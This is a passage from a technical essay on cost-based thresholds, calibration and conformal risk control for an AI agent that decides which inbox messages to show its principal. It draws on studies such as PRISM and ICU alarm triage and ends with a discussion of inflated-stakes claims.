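The first condition is doubtful for rare decisive items. Gans shows that, for the log loss, it holds only if neither class weight exceeds 1. Weights of 1 for a decisive message and 1/499 for an ordinary one meet this requirement, but weights of 499 and 1 do not, despite having the same ratio. By Gans's formula, the first pair halves the reward for telling apart messages near the 0.2% threshold, and the second multiplies it by about 250. The class weights described earlier, 1,000 and about 1, resemble the second pair. Weighting could therefore help a model learn about rare items,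 although Byrd and Lipton's experiments suggest that the effect may fade in large networks.

Gans also identifies a case in which building the costs into training is better. People find probabilities hard to use. In one study that Gans cites, radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the AI's scores were well calibrated. A cruder tool with the costs built in may then serve them better. If a user would consult either tool, the cruder one is better when

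attention needed per bit of information > value lost with the cruder tool / bits of information saved

If the cruder tool loses the user 20 minutes a week but gives them ten fewer bits to process, it is better than the more detailed tool when each bit takes more than two minutes to process. The user may also ignore the more detailed tool entirely, and then its extra information is worthless.

This matters less for a triaging agent, which can apply the threshold itself and show the principal only the result. Gans notes that a designer can keep calibrated training and present the model's output as simple recommendations. Ordinary code should compare the probability with the threshold, because Yamin and colleagues found that language models often make decisions inconsistent with their own probabilities.

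Training for one specific goal can still help when that goal is unlikely to change. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) trained models to raise fewer false alarms at a fixed miss rate. They raised fewer than models adjusted after training, but their log loss was higher, so they would be a worse starting point if the goal changed.

### PRISM: when to speak up

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply costs at the decision in an agent that offers help unprompted. The agent estimates the probability that the user needs help (p_need) and the probability that they would accept an offer (p_accept). It speaks if

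p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

The rule compares the expected cost of speaking with the expected cost of staying silent, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a miss. Speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p_accept) × C_FA, because an offer the user refuses is a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of p_accept × p_need × C_FN, because it does harm only if the user needed the help and would have accepted it.

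With the inbox costs of 1 and 499 minutes, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Chance that help is needed | Chance of acceptance required |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that need and acceptance are independent, which is often untrue of mail. Suppose a letter has a 2% chance of being a real claim, and the principal would welcome a warning only if it were. Both probabilities are then 2%, below the required 9.1%, so the agent stays silent. The warning has a 2% chance of being both needed and welcome, but the formula gives 0.04%. If the formula counted the need only once, the result would be 2%, ten times the 0.2% threshold.

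Fu and colleagues tested the system on 233 clips from ProactiveBench, which records user activity in coding, writing and daily life. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,800 examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Precision in this table is the share of suggestions that were correct.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 72.4% |
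| Qwen3-8B before this training | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 98.9% | 77.1% |

This is a good result for a small model, and human judges also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1. But several systems had recall near 100% because they spoke too often, so the benchmark mainly tests restraint. Help is also needed far more often than in the running example. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts about 24% of its test events as requiring a suggestion. The best of its nine methods for ranking those events had an area under the ROC curve of 0.738, a separation of about 0.9. In the running example, an agent with that separation would show 111 messages a week and catch only 37% of the decisive ones.

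The benchmark also counts help as correct only if the user both needs it and would accept it, so an agent could withhold every needed warning that users would refuse and still have perfect recall. Three language models supplied the labels by majority vote. Their labels matched those of human judges on 89% of a sample, but that agreement doesn't address the problem, because the humans were also judging whether users were likely to accept the help.

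### How bad probabilities spoil a good rule

Fu and colleagues also tested three thresholds on Qwen3-8B before training it or calibrating its probabilities.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 92.4% | 72.0% |
| Based on costs alone | 38.5% | 59.7% |
| Based on costs and need | 72.4% | 68.3% |

They attribute the poor results of the cost-based rules to bad calibration, which can certainly cause them. As in the earlier example, an agent that states a tenth of each true probability still ranks messages correctly, but its recall at the 0.2% threshold falls from 74% to 31% when the separation is 2.

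Calibration may not be the whole explanation here, though. Under the published formula, including need can only raise the threshold, because p_need is never above 1. If the rules used the same acceptance scores, the third should have had lower recall than the second, but its recall was almost twice as high. An appendix gives a different formula as the code's default:

C_FN × p_need / (C_FA + C_FN × p_need)

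This threshold equals one minus the published one, so it requires more confidence when help is more needed or a miss is more harmful. That would explain why the third rule caught more than the second. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against cost-based thresholds.

Calibration helped the trained model somewhat. It raised precision from 74.8% to 77.1% with almost no change in recall, and reduced the average error in the acceptance probabilities from 13.2 to 7.4 percentage points. A 7.4-point error may do little harm near a threshold of 50%, but it is 37 times the inbox threshold.

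*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold, since elsewhere it is enough to know which side a message falls on. But checking a predicted probability of 0.2% to within about a factor of two would take around ten decisive messages, and so about 5,000 messages with scores near 0.2%.

Calibration is also only a property of averages, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) emphasises. Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 messages a 0.15% probability of being decisive, and 0.15% of such messages do prove decisive. If 100 of them are court letters, each with a 1% chance of being decisive, showing those letters would take 100 minutes and save 500 minutes on average. The agent hides them all because it gives them the same 0.15% as the other messages, even though its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

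### Limiting the miss rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a way to limit misses without calibrated probabilities. It needs only the agent's scores and a set of messages known to be decisive. For a maximum average miss rate of α, the developer picks the strictest threshold that satisfies

(misses among n known decisive messages + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next decisive message as a miss. With 50 known decisive messages and a limit of 10%, the agent may miss at most four at the chosen threshold, because (4 + 1)/(50 + 1) is 9.8%.

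Even with no misses, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a low limit requires many examples. With too few examples, the only safe choice is to show everything.

| Maximum average miss rate | Decisive examples needed | Time to collect them at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 weeks |
| 5% | 19 | 19 weeks |
| 1% | 99 | almost 2 years |

More calibration examples also reduce the number of messages a person has to read. With a separation of 2 and a limit of 10%, an agent calibrated on nine examples would show about 330 messages a week on average, and one calibrated on 50 would show about 260. Both figures are far above the 90 that minimise total cost, so a low miss rate can be a poor goal in itself.

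The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, so the miss rate with a particular set may be higher than guaranteed. With nine examples, there is a 13% chance that the true miss rate is above 20%.

The method also assumes that the known and future messages are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but this is often untrue of mail. If the known examples come from messages the agent has shown, they will lack the kinds it hides, and the guarantee won't cover those. Senders also change their wording over time. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) allows for such changes by weighting the examples, for instance in favour of recent ones, but weighting can't correct for kinds of message that are missing from the examples.

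Finally, the loss must be bounded and must never rise as the agent shows more. A loss based on recall meets this condition, but one based on effective recall does not, because a tired principal reads a smaller share of a longer brief. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can rise, provided the procedure is stable, which roughly means that one more example would hardly change the result.

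A guarantee about all messages is much weaker than one about decisive messages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* that if a method covers the right answer for at least 1 − α of all cases, it covers at least 1 − α/π of the important ones, where π is their base rate. If 0.1% of messages are decisive, an overall error limit of 0.1% or more guarantees nothing about them.

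They tested this on 123 lung cancer patients, of whom 28 died within two years. After a correction for the lower death rate in this group, the share of patients the system sent for human review fell from 100% to 42.5%. Overall coverage barely changed, at 91%, but among the patients who died, the system released 39% without review. Calibrating separately on the deaths reduced that figure to 1.7%, but the system then sent 96% of patients for review. The calibration sets contained about seven deaths on average, fewer than the nine that a 10% limit requires.

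More data can make useful limits possible. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) used 5,037 alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of them false. The system could keep an alarm, suppress it or leave it for review. Syed and Yasaei required 95% confidence that no more than 5% of suppressed alarms were genuine. On the standard test set, the system suppressed 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones.

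The share of suppressed alarms that are genuine is the elusion rate discussed earlier. A 5% limit on it would be useless for an inbox where only 0.1% of messages are decisive, because discarding every message would meet it. The limit also applies only on average. In a separate set of tests, 7.5% of the suppressed alarms without a usable pulse signal were genuine, compared with 2.9% of those with complete signals. Similarly, a filter could meet a limit set for all mail while exceeding it for letters from strangers.

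Syed and Yasaei also found that considering many possible rules makes a guarantee harder to get, because each extra rule is another chance to pass by luck. With 885 candidate rules, they estimate that a 5% limit would require about 4,000 labelled alarms, including more than 1,100 genuine ones. In their stricter tests, a fixed list of 885 rules met the limit in one of 15 runs, while a shorter list chosen on separate data met it in eight.

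### Named classes, second looks and reserved slots

Simpler rules can protect some decisive items without a statistical guarantee. The agent can show every message in named classes, such as letters from a court or fraud alerts from the principal's bank. It should identify these classes by verified sender rather than by wording, because anyone can write "final notice". A class is worth showing in full if more than one in 500 of its messages is decisive. If the named classes contain half of the decisive items and the agent catches 74% of the rest, its overall recall is 87%. Fu and colleagues also call for hard constraints so that an agent cannot suppress critical security warnings on cost grounds.

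Named classes cover only the cases somebody has thought of. For messages outside those classes, the agent can take a second look when the score is close to the threshold. PRISM used slower reasoning on about 11% of cases, which raised precision from 71% to 79% and left recall at 100%. Using slow reasoning on every case did worse, with a precision of 75%.

PRISM defines "close" as within ten percentage points, which would cover almost the whole inbox at a threshold of 0.2%. A range of odds works better, such as a quarter to four times the threshold odds. With a separation of 2, this range contains about 24% of the mail and 43% of the decisive messages. Suppose the second look is as accurate as the first and uses independent evidence, such as attachments or the principal's calendar.

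| Messages given a second look | Recall | Messages shown per week | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 90 | 218 min |
| Those near the threshold | 85% | 53 | 130 min |
| All | 88% | 49 | 110 min |

Rechecking a quarter of the mail brings most of the benefit. Rereading the same text would help much less, because the agent would probably repeat its mistakes.

Reserved slots can reach decisive messages that score far below the threshold, which a second look cannot. Suppose an agent shows its top 50 messages and adds five at random from the other 950. Each withheld message then has a 0.5% chance of being picked. With a separation of 2, the slots would find a missed decisive item about once in ten years. Reading the five extra messages would take five minutes a week and save less than one minute a week on average.

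Random slots provide labels for withheld items, which ease the apple-tasting problem described earlier. One principal learns little from five labels a week, but 10,000 principals who pooled their labels would find about 19 missed decisive items a week.

Reserving slots for an unfamiliar class can be worthwhile, as the trial of letters from unfamiliar official senders was in the earlier example. A designer could reserve most of the slots for such classes and fill one or two at random, since nobody knows every class that the agent undervalues.

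### Asking about costs

All of these thresholds depend on how bad a miss is, but few people could put a number on C_FN. They could more easily answer a concrete question, such as "How many useless messages would you read to avoid missing one letter like this?" If the answer is 500, the threshold is a probability of about 1 in 500. The agent should ask separately about a few cases, such as a late fee, a lost customer and a lawsuit, because the same person may answer 20 for the first and 5,000 for the last.

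The answers can be rough, as the table shows for a separation of 2 and a true figure of 500.

| Principal's answer | Messages shown per week | Total cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 353 min |
| 250 | 46 | 236 min |
| 500 | 90 | 218 min |
| 1,000 | 159 | 239 min |
| 5,000 | 423 | 441 min |

An answer wrong by a factor of two loses about 20 minutes a week, but one wrong by a factor of ten loses 135 or more. To catch large errors, the agent can show the principal what an answer would have meant, such as "Last week you would have seen these 40 extra messages." A principal who finds that list absurd can change the answer before missing anything.

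A developer also needs to measure the two costs from the same baseline. Elkan warns against sets of costs that make no economic sense. For example, a developer who counts a miss as 500 minutes lost and a catch as 500 minutes gained counts the same loss twice and will set the threshold at half the right level.

The harm from a miss or an interruption also changes over time, though Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat it as fixed. A miss usually does more harm near a deadline, and an interruption does less when the user is visibly stuck. Asking about every change would use up the interruption budget, so the agent could instead ask once how the principal values each kind of loss and infer the timing from deadlines in the messages.

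### Tiny chances of huge losses

A rule based on expected cost seems vulnerable to senders who claim huge stakes. Suppose a stranger writes that the café owner will lose $10 million unless they reply today. If the agent gives this a one in a million chance of being true, seeing the message is worth about $10, so the agent should show it to an owner whose time is worth a dollar a minute. A sender who writes $10 billion seems to deserve far more attention, and a thousand such messages could fill the owner's week. Philosophers call a similar puzzle Pascal's mugging.

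Part of the answer is to lower the probability as the claimed loss grows. Anyone can add zeros to a number, so a larger figure is little evidence of a larger loss. The owner also cannot lose more than they have. If the business and everything else they own are worth $2 million, the loss is at most $2 million, and the message is worth at most $2.

Without using the owner's attention, the agent can then look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a case number it can check with the court. Suppose 90% of real claims of this kind include a valid number and 0.1% of false ones do. A valid number makes the claim about 900 times as likely to be real and raises the message's value from $2 to about $1,800. Without one, the value falls to 20 cents and the agent should withhold the message.

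A strict evidence requirement also causes misses. One in ten of the real claims in this example has no case number, and a neighbour who writes that water is coming under the café door won't have one either. When proof is missing, the agent should therefore lower its estimate of the probability that the message is genuine, by an amount that depends on the kind of message, rather than reject it automatically.

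A lower cap on losses is simpler but cruder. If the agent counts no loss as more than $10,000, it will never show a message with less than a one in 10,000 chance of being real. That stops most inflated claims, but it also hides a message with a one in 20,000 chance of costing the owner the whole $2 million, although seeing it would be worth $100.

A cap on attention avoids that distortion. The agent could reserve five minutes a week, and no more, for unverified claims of very large losses and show the most plausible ones. But senders could flood the agent with false claims. If five claims fit in that time and 1,000 false claims look as plausible as a real one, the real one has about a 0.5% chance of being shown. An attention cap therefore works best after the agent has checked the evidence. Neither cap should apply to the legal letter from the earlier example, because a 2% chance of being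 real is not tiny.

Some designers prefer an objective that focuses on the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5% of weeks. CVaR can reveal a danger that an overall average hides, but it makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse. If losses from misses occur in fewer than 5% of weeks, they all fall within the worst 5%, and CVaR gives them 20 times their normal weight. The minute spent reading a message is certain, so its weight stays the same. The threshold for showing a message could therefore fall from 0.2% to about 0.01%, and inflated claims would benefit as much as real ones.

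CVaR is also hard to estimate, because the worst 5% of a year is only two or three weeks. In a test on battery storage, the method for controlling CVaR in *Conformal Risk Training* performed better with a larger calibration set. One person's mail would supply very few of those worst weeks.
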